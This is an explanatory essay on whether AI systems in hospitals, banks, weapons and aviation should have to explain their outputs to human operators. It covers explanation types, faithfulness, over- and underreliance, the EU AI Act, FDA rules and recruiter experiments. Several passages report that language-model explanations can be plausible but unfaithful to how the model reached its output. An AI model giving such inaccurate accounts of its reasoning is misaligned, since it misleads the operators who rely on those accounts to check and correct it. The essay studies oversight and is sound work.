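# Requiring AI systems to explain their decisions to human operators in high-stakes settings

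## What operators, explanations and reliance are

AI systems now give advice in hospitals, banks, courts and military headquarters, and a person usually has to decide what to do with it. Many of these systems use opaque models, which means people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs, even with full access to their workings. An explanation requirement would make those who build or deploy such a system give reasons for its output to the person acting on it. Explanations can be part of human oversight, the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system.

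Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the idea of explaining AI decisions back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, so the program could list the ones behind a diagnosis. A modern model learns its patterns from data and often has no such rules to list.

Suppose a nurse is caring for six patients on a hospital ward at three in the morning. An alert has just flagged one of them, a 67-year-old man who had bowel surgery two days ago, as being at high risk of deteriorating within eight hours. His pulse is 112 and he is breathing 24 times a minute. The nurse can dismiss the alert or call the doctor on duty, which would take both of them away from other patients.

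The man and all the figures for him and his ward are invented, but this kind of system is real. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index, made by the American medical-records software company Epic, since its release in 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group in the United States have tried another system, CONCERN, which puts a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient. Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribing clinicians who had used CONCERN for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022).

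### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The nurse is the operator, the person who uses, supervises or can override an AI system while it is working. The patient is the affected person, whom the decision concerns. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) splits the operator's role between "operators", who give the system its input and receive its output, and "executors", who make the decision. On the ward one nurse does both jobs, but in a military operation an analyst uses the system and a commander gives the order.

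She wants to know only whether this alert is worth a phone call. An explanation helps if it lets her check the system's reasons against things she knows that aren't in its records. CONCERN, for example, bases its predictions on how often nurses write notes and take vital signs, and on what they write, on the theory that worried nurses chart differently. One physician told Schwartz and colleagues of a patient whose score had turned yellow when unrelated matters required a lot of charting. A nurse who can see that note-taking drove the score can discount it in seconds.

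The patient or his family will later ask why nobody came and whether they can challenge what happened. A developer wants to find and fix faults that recur across thousands of patients. An auditor, who may be a regulator or the hospital's own investigator, has to establish afterwards whether the system and its users followed the rules.

These aims can conflict. Some nurses told Schwartz and colleagues that they had changed their charting, or would, to make the CONCERN score match their own view of the patient. That is reasonable, but it alters the data the model uses to make predictions. People may also want explanations for different reasons. Martens and colleagues list five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, revealing faulty reasoning in time to correct it, improving the model, and long-term learning. The nurse needs an explanation to reveal faulty reasoning,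 but a supplier may care more about acceptance, which an explanation can win without helping her.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information about why a system gave one output rather than another. For the man on the ward, it could take any of six forms.

| Kind | What the nurse might read |
|---|---|
| Readable rule | Alert if pulse is above 110 and breathing rate is above 22. |
| Feature attribution | Breathing rate 45, pulse 35, age 12, temperature 8 (shares out of 100). |
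| Counterfactual | Had the pulse been 100, no alert. |
| Similar past case | A woman of 70 with similar readings, two days after the same operation, went to intensive care six hours later. |
| Written rationale | Fast breathing and a raised pulse after bowel surgery suggest an early infection. |
| Chain of thought | Breathing has gone from 16 to 24 since noon. Pain could do that, but he has had his painkillers and the pulse is up too. Infection more likely. High risk. |

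A readable rule differs from the other forms of explanation because it can be the model itself. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output, so a nurse who has read the rule has read the whole computation. Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. It scores how much each input contributed to that output. Counterfactuals and similar cases are usually produced this way too. Language models write the last two forms, chain of thought and rationales. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so it may use it to reach that answer, but it writes a rationale, as the table uses the term, afterwards.

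All of these explanations leave something out. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that only identify the inputs a model used from those that also show how it used them. "Age 12" is the first kind, so the nurse cannot tell whether the model treated 67 as a reason for concern or for reassurance. Counterfactuals are incomplete because several can be true at once and somebody chooses which to display. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant what income, job tenure and loan size would have won approval, but withholds the equally true fact that a man would have got the loan.

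An explanation of the alert also doesn't explain the illness, even when it is worded as if it did. A drug that slowed the man's pulse to 100 would stop the alert but not treat any infection. Many of the clinicians in the CONCERN interviews wanted to know the one value that had changed a patient's status to yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues reply that many predictive systems can't be simplified in this way, and that reading the result as a cause would be inaccurate.

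Confidence scores often appear beside explanations and get confused with them. A confidence score shows a nurse how likely an alert is to be right, but not why it appeared. Clinicians differ on how much they want one. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia, and six raised the need to show how certain a prediction is or how it might be biased. None of the CONCERN users asked for an accuracy figure until the interviewer brought it up. The Australians were looking at a prototype, whereas the CONCERN users had real patients and mostly judged the system by whether it agreed with their own impressions of those patients.

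General documentation covers the system as a whole, including its training data, accuracy and intended patients. One physician wanted to know whether CONCERN had been trained only on data from intensive-care patients, and would not have trusted it on other wards if so. That is useful to know, but the answer is the same for every patient, so it cannot help the nurse distinguish one alert from another.

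### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must define and test these properties separately, because an explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the model behind the man's alert gave most weight to how often the evening shift had taken his blood pressure, but the screen displays the sentence about infection. The sentence is medically sensible, and the nurse may even be right to act on it, but it doesn't describe how the model produced the alert. She has no way of knowing that the alert rests on frequent readings, which the evening shift may have taken for some harmless reason. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where a decision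 has legal consequences, as when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Reading an explanation carefully does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. The Australian interviews support this. Rahman and colleagues showed participants correct alerts, each with two lists of contributing factors produced by different post-hoc methods. For one patient, the vital sign that had set off the alarm was the top factor on one list and missing from the other. Such disagreements largely did not trouble participants so long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility. Even a list that includes the sign behind the alarm is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model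 can predict the right event for odd reasons.

Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, though the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its answer. An explanation can therefore be useful but unfaithful, and a requirement has to specify whether explanations must be useful or faithful. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so they would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs.

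Language models have intensified the dispute because their explanations are so readable. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, because the model generates an explanation by the same process as the prediction, without access to a record of how it reached the prediction. The explanations still carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which other models tried to predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This is a solid average gain, but with about two thirds of the errors remaining, it offers little reassurance to an operator judging a single case, such as a nurse responding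 to one alert.

### Following and rejecting advice

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates the two because people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as our nurse would if ward policy required her to call the doctor at every red mark. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether she follows the alert and whether the alert is correct.

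| | Nurse follows the alert | Nurse rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| Alert is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is following an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Trust calibration means matching one's reliance on a system to how likely it is to be right.

In an invented example, 50 patients deteriorate over 1,000 patient-nights. The system flags 40 of them, along with 60 patients who would have been fine, so 40 of its 100 alerts are right. This many false alarms doesn't necessarily mean the system is bad, because false alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and clears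 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer.

How often an operator agrees with a system is a very poor measure of calibration, which depends on telling right alerts from wrong ones case by case. A nurse who tossed a coin over each of the 100 alerts, of which 40 are right, would follow about 20 right ones and 30 wrong ones. A colleague who also followed 50, but chose well, might follow 35 right ones and 15 wrong ones. Both would agree with the system about half the time, but the nurse who tossed a coin would turn away about 20 patients who needed help, and the colleague five.

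The counts also need to be weighted by the harm each kind of mistake can do. A nurse who follows all 100 alerts overrelies on them 60 times, but she may still be acting sensibly if an unnecessary check takes ten minutes and a missed patient may die.

Researchers measure reliance in different ways. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme that records the person's own decision before the advice appears and scores only the cases where the two differ. If the nurse had already decided to call before she saw the red mark, her call is no evidence that she relied on it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simple table and ten used this stricter scheme, so two studies that both report "overreliance" may have measured different things.

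Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or to miss what the system does not flag. Definitions often cover only the first part, as that of Herrewijnen and colleagues does. The second part matters on the invented ward, where ten patients deteriorated with no red mark beside their names. A busy nurse may have checked them less often because the mark was missing. Operators do not always defer to the system. One CONCERN nurse described spending all day with a patient and wondering why the circle was still not red. Schwartz and colleagues saw no inclination to overrely among their interviewees, but these people were describing their own habits to an interviewer from the CONCERN team. Some operators instead discount a system's advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion.

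### How strong a requirement

People who agree that an AI system "should have to explain its decisions" may have different obligations in mind. The strictest is a condition of use, under which the hospital may not switch the system on unless every alert comes with an explanation of the prescribed kind. Under a duty to provide information, the supplier or the hospital must give the nurse certain facts and may be penalized for withholding them, but the hospital can keep using an opaque model. A recommended practice, such as a line in a professional guideline, is not binding, although a hospital that ignored it might have to justify doing so after a patient died.

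The choice matters because a condition of use can force a hospital to stop using a system that works. The invented ward would lose 40 correct warnings along with the 60 false ones, so a condition of use may need a stronger argument than a guideline does. The wording also matters, because a supplier could satisfy a rule that requires only "an explanation" with the sentence about infection, whether or not it describes what the model did. "Transparency" is even vaguer. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) says that in the European Union's AI Act the term covers both technical documentation and information that lets the organisation using a system interpret its output.

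## What current rules require operators to be told

Most current rules on AI in high-stakes work are meant to give operators enough information to judge an output and act on it. Few require an explanation of how the model reached that output, and those that come closest add a qualification such as "where applicable". The rules also differ on who should receive the information.

### The European Union's AI Act

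The AI Act became law in 2024, and its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The second covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I.

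The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. On the invented ward, the provider is a software company, the deployer is the hospital, and the nurse is one of the people the hospital assigns to oversee the system.

Providers come first. In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a provider must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This sets the standard by what the hospital can do with an alert, and leaves open how much of the model anyone has to see. The provider must also supply instructions for use. These have to cover:

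- the system's intended purpose, and its tested level of accuracy
- foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the arrangements for human oversight, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs
- the maintenance the system needs, and any changes to it that the provider has planned in advance.

Other items are conditional. The provider must describe the system's performance for specific groups of people, and the data behind the system, only "when appropriate". It must describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable".

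Providers must therefore report accuracy, but they must describe an explanation feature only if the system has one. For the invented ward, the instructions would have to include figures like the 40 correct alerts in every 100, and a warning if the system does worse where nurses take fewer readings. If the system had no explanation feature, the provider could argue that the item on explanations did not apply. A regulator could reply that the general duty still holds, and that a hospital cannot interpret a bare red mark and use it appropriately. The wording supports either argument, and the outcome probably depends on whether accuracy figures and training are enough for a hospital to use the alerts well.

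Even a full set of instructions is only general documentation, which the hospital receives before the system goes live.

Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, deals more directly with the nurse. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean on the ward |
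|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misses some patients, and notice if alerts stop altogether |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a missing red mark does not mean a patient is well |
| Interpret the output correctly, given the interpretation tools available | Know that "high risk" refers to the next eight hours |
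| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Dismiss the alert |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switch it off, or have somebody do so |

Only the third ability has much to do with explanations, and the Act mentions interpretation tools there as an example of what to take into account. None of the five gives the nurse a right to know why the system flagged this man. She must be free to dismiss the alert, but she has to base that decision on what she knows about the patient and about the system in general. The second ability requires only that she can stay aware of automation bias, and whether awareness makes people less prone to it is an empirical question.

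The Act imposes a different safeguard for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. They check the match itself and need no explanation of how the software arrived at it. The safeguard has a large gap, because EU or national law can lift it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

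The hospital, as the deployer, also has duties. Article 26, again in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, though these are more useful to investigators than to staff on shift. If an Annex III system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is in use.

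Article 26 therefore requires the hospital to choose and train the nurse properly, but does not specify what it should tell her about any single alert. Training might fill some of the gap, but the EU has loosened its general training duty, which covers all AI systems. Organisations once had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 keeps its stricter wording on competence for people who oversee high-risk systems.

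The Act gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not the operator. Under Article 86, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the decision was based on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They must also consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

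Those two items describe an organisation's decision, and the model may be only a small part of it. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim after a system scores it as suspicious. The office might explain that the score sent the file to a caseworker, who then found undeclared income. That could be a clear and honest answer, but it leaves out why the score was high. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must give people enough insight to challenge decisions effectively. If the score was the real reason for the refusal, it is hard to see how a claimant could do that without learning why the system gave that score.

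Article 86 also covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, such as systems that help to run road traffic or electricity supply. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For instance, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The man on the ward would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but a deterioration alert on a surgical ward is more likely to count as a medical device under Annex I.

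The customer's right to an explanation may still help operators indirectly. A bank that has to explain a refusal needs staff who understand how the score affected the decision, which gives it a reason to ask its supplier for more than the minimum information. But the customer gets the explanation after the decision, too late to help the loan officer avoid a mistake.

### When the European duties begin

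The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

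Under the European Union's Omnibus, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies. If the ward's alert system is a medical device that first went on sale in early 2028, a hospital could buy it in 2030 without the provider having met Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

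The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page for *Article 86* gives the same date. On paper, affected persons can already ask for an explanation, but operators are not yet entitled to one.

The right may have little practical effect yet. It applies to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke the right before then. A customer could answer that Article 86 refers to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already public. The bank might then cite the exemption for older systems, which covers the whole Act. The bank's case looks somewhat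 stronger on the text, but a court may have to settle the matter.

Once Articles 13 and 14 apply, a provider will not be able to sell a high-risk system lawfully without meeting them. But they require information that lets people use the system properly, and a provider can often supply that without explaining individual outputs.

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, goes a little further. Since 22 January 2026, it has required companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results. The plan must cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data. The main criteria are closer to the reasons for an output than anything in Article 13. But the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, which gives the most leeway to companies with the most opaque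 models. The law also doesn't require that operators receive the explanation before they have to act.

### Medical software in the United States

American law can exempt software from medical device regulation if it explains its recommendations to clinicians. A company that sells a medical device normally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective, which can be slow and expensive. In December 2016 Congress removed some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

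Software must meet four criteria to qualify. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace. Second, it must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily use. Third, it must support recommendations to a health professional, rather than to patients or their carers. Fourth, it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

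The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give her four things for this review:

1. The purpose of the software, including which professionals should use it and for which patients.
2. The medical information it needs as input, with guidance on how to obtain that information and how good it has to be.
3. A plain-language account of how the software works and how its makers tested it. This covers the general method, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies.
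4. Information about the particular patient that bears on the recommendation, along with anything relevant that is unknown, such as a missing or unexpected value.

The first three items are general documentation and overlap heavily with Article 13. The third covers the software's logic, but a summary of the method doesn't explain how the software reached a particular result. From a description such as "A statistical model trained on 200,000 hospital stays" (an invented example), the nurse would learn roughly what kind of software she was using, but nothing about the man in front of her.

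Only the fourth item changes from case to case. On the ward, the nurse might learn from it that the system had used a pulse of 112 and a breathing rate of 24, and that it had no recent blood test. She could then check whether a reading was out of date or belonged to another patient, but not how the model had weighed the readings.

The FDA does not extend the exemption to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a clinician making such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. For example, an earlier edition of the guidance, from 2022, treated software that detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. A warning that a patient may deteriorate within eight hours leaves the clinician more time than a stroke alarm does, but it still concerns a possible emergency, and a company would be unwise to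 assume that the software is exempt.

For urgent software, the FDA will not accept even a good explanation as a substitute for regulation, so the company has to show that the product is safe and effective. The same applies to software that reads scans, because it fails the first criterion whatever it displays to the radiologist.

None of this requires a company to explain its software. A company that cannot or will not show the basis of its recommendations may still sell the product as a device if it meets the FDA's device requirements. The four items are also recommendations, because guidance does not bind companies as the statute does. This approach lets hospitals keep accurate models that are opaque, but it gives companies a financial reason to present their software as reviewable, and a busy clinician may never carry out the review on which the exemption depends.

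### Weapons and aviation

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes. In the United States, the Department of Defense sets policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

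The directive separately calls for weapons that incorporate AI to use technologies and data sources that are transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. These personnel could include engineers, testers and commanders as well as operators, and they could meet this requirement months before anyone uses the weapon. The wording does not entitle an operator who sees a vehicle marked as hostile to know which features led to the label. The directive relies more on realistic testing, training and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use.

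Civil aviation regulators come closest to asking for explanations of individual outputs. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It defines explainability as a system's ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time.

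EASA distinguishes between two audiences for explanations. Engineers and accident investigators need them to develop a system and to work out later what went wrong. End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need what EASA calls operational explainability. A company seeking approval should decide what explanation, if any, the user needs for each output that matters to their task. It should present that explanation clearly and in a form that helps the user judge whether the output is appropriate. It should also decide when to show the explanation, based partly on how urgent the situation is, and let the user ask for more detail.

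EASA's approach makes a company justify what explanation it gives for each output and when. For example, a tool might advise a controller to turn an aircraft left to avoid a conflict with another aircraft. If the conflict is ten minutes away, the company might show the predicted paths of both aircraft and let the controller open a fuller account. If it is 40 seconds away, the company might show only the instruction and leave the rest until afterwards. EASA's approach allows both, but it also expects the company to ensure that the explanation is valid, not merely plausible.

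This remains guidance for companies that want approval. In November 2025 EASA formally proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, that would turn much of the work into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, including the human factors in how end users work with it. Aviation needs its own rules because Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft systems. The European Union's Omnibus instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain rules under aviation law. Those rules will therefore determine what pilots and controllers are told, and could require more than the AI Act would have.

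### Doubts about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has questioned whether a person with the right information will oversee a system well. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an EDPS technical paper that does not interpret the law, defines oversight as "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Both standards require more than a right to intervene. A hospital could comply fully with Article 14 and still meet neither standard if its nurses followed incorrect alerts and dismissed correct ones.

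Much of the paper lists assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken, such as that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. Systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on. The EDPS therefore wants systems to give confidence scores, and automated decision systems to give "a clear rationale" as well, so that operators can assess whether a decision's logic is sound. This is more than Article 13 clearly requires, but the paper is not legally binding.

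Another mistaken assumption is that operators have real authority to decide. They may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct, or because the system seems better informed than they are. If our nurse dismisses the alert and the man deteriorates, the record will show that she had a warning, while an unnecessary call to the doctor would take ten minutes of her time. The EDPS gives a starker case from 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and a better explanation of the grades would not have given it that power.

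The EDPS also argues in the paper that a decision can still count as automated after a person signs it off. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS argues that when operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting on its own and design its oversight accordingly. It suggests, for example, an interface that prompts critical thinking.

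The EDPS also lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a mistaken assumption. This is compatible with its request for a clear rationale, because an operator can use a rationale only if she has the time to read it, the knowledge to question it and the authority to act on her doubts. Of the rules that apply to operators, Article 26 comes closest to securing those conditions, because it requires competence, training, authority and support. It will not bind a hospital using an AI medical device until August 2028 at the earliest.

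## The case for requiring explanations

### What doctors and pilots asked for

In the 1970s, doctors could already question MYCIN, a rule-based program, about its advice. Researchers at Stanford University built it to help doctors identify the bacteria behind a severe infection and choose drugs to treat it. Doctors answered questions about the patient, and the program applied hundreds of if-then rules to the answers. When a question came up, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion it had already reached.

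Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, then helped survey doctors about what they would want from such programs. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions came first, averaging 1.42. "Should never make an error in treatment planning" came 13th, at -0.25, and "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" came 14th, at -0.45.

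Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Their survey doesn't quite support this, because they never asked the doctors to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did. A doctor who doesn't demand perfection may still care a great deal whether a program is wrong 5% or 15% of the time. The sample was also narrow, since 85 of the doctors had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and the rest worked at Stanford or nearby. Almost half had never used a computer, so they had to imagine what they were rating.

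The survey recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that doctors find understandable and persuasive. This was fairly safe for MYCIN, because its explanations could only cite the rules it had actually used, but a modern system can give doctors persuasive reasons that played no part in its decision.

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how people work with automation, described "automation surprises" in airliners, in which a cockpit computer does something the crew did not expect and cannot explain. Often the crew has lost track of which mode the computer is in. Suppose one dial sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who enters 3.3, meaning degrees, may get 3,300 feet a minute, a far steeper descent than she wanted. The engineers who wrote the system's rules could have explained every one of them afterwards, but the pilot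 needed to know what the computer was doing, and why, while she still had time to correct it.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

A sceptic could reply that patients and passengers need good decisions, whatever doctors and pilots would like to know. The philosopher Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, takes up this challenge. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and tries to show that explanations are still worth having. His argument has four steps:

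1. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on how she uses the system as well as on how accurate it is.
2. People use accurate but opaque advice badly. Some ignore it when it is right and others follow it when it is wrong.
3. Organisations improve their decisions over time by correcting mistakes, which is harder when nobody knows the reasons behind them.
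4. Explanations should help with both problems, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want them.

The first step is hard to dispute. If the nurse on the hypothetical ward dismisses every alert, her patients gain nothing from the system's accuracy. The second and fourth steps need evidence.

### Two experiments with accurate advice

For the second step, Buijsman draws on an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). He reports that participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate and could revise their own. They earned extra money for each correct answer. Machines do better than people at this task. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), an earlier study found that unaided people judged at most 62% of such reviews correctly, while a simple statistical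 model got about 87% right.

Buijsman reports that the system's advice did not help participants in the control group, who were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases, and he blames the poor result on this reluctance to switch.

Reluctance alone cannot explain these figures. A review is either genuine or deceptive, so in every disagreement exactly one side is right. If participants had switched in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen from 55.5% to about 64%, closing 28% of the gap to the system's 86%. Their accuracy fell instead, so either they gave way to wrong advice more often than to right advice, or the system did much worse than 86% on the reviews they saw. The second possibility is plausible, because the model in *Dissenting Explanations* was wrong on 8 of the 20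 hotel reviews shown to participants. If something similar happened here, participants had better grounds for trusting themselves than the 86% suggests, and the experiment is weak evidence that they disregarded accurate advice.

The other experiment tested professionals. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell’Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check every decision. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with a system how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications and received feedback, and he analysed their decisions on the other 32.

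| Help the recruiter had | Decisions that were right | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| AI that was 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30 |
| AI that was 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.2 | 19 |
| AI that was always right | 84.8% | 7.8 | 19 |

These figures are the average for recruiters who worked alone plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of each system's effect. The original results only partly support Buijsman's report that recruiters with the 85% system did worse than those with the 75% system, spent less time and clicked on less information. The two groups' shares of right decisions differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The gap is clearer only in the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, and even there it is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Recruiters with the better system spent much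 less time on each application, but the difference in clicks could be chance.

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins draws the opposite lesson from the same data. He points out that recruiters with the 85% system were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. He argues that they overruled the system too often, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions praised the better system more warmly, which may have affected how recruiters behaved. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the accuracy gap again, but he has more confidence in the result on time.

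Even after these corrections, the experiment supports Buijsman's second step. An AI system that was ten percentage points more accurate did not measurably improve the recruiters' decisions. The always-right system raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by about 17 points but that of experienced recruiters by only 11, because the experienced ones were more inclined to overrule it. Removing the person, as Collins suggests, makes most sense when that person knows nothing useful that the system doesn't. The nurse on the ward, however, can see and talk to her patient, so she may learn things the system doesn't know.

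Dell'Acqua's experiment shows that people lose much of the value of accurate advice. However, he gave none of the recruiters an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether explanations would recover that value.

### How reasons could help

Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a simple mathematical model of why people stop checking, which helps show what an explanation might change. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Checking the case reduces the decision-maker's payoff by C but guarantees that she gets it right. She therefore checks only if the AI's advice leaves her with a chance of error greater than C.

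Suppose C is 0.1. A mediocre system leaves her 85% sure of the answer, so she checks, and she is always right. A better system leaves her 92% sure. Checking is no longer worthwhile, so she accepts the advice and is wrong 8% of the time. The better system leads to worse decisions, although she behaves sensibly in both cases.

The model doesn't include explanations, but they are easy to add. If an explanation pointed the operator to the evidence and cut the cost of checking to 0.05, she would check the better system's advice too. An explanation that was merely persuasive might leave her 97% sure without making the system any more accurate, and she would stop checking again.

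Buijsman similarly argues that a good explanation takes less effort to check than a bare answer, so an operator is less likely to stop paying attention. He cites a few trials in which explanations designed for a particular task reduced overreliance. He argues that a good explanation can also reduce underreliance, since a person who sees that the system used the right evidence sensibly has grounds for accepting an answer she would otherwise have rejected.

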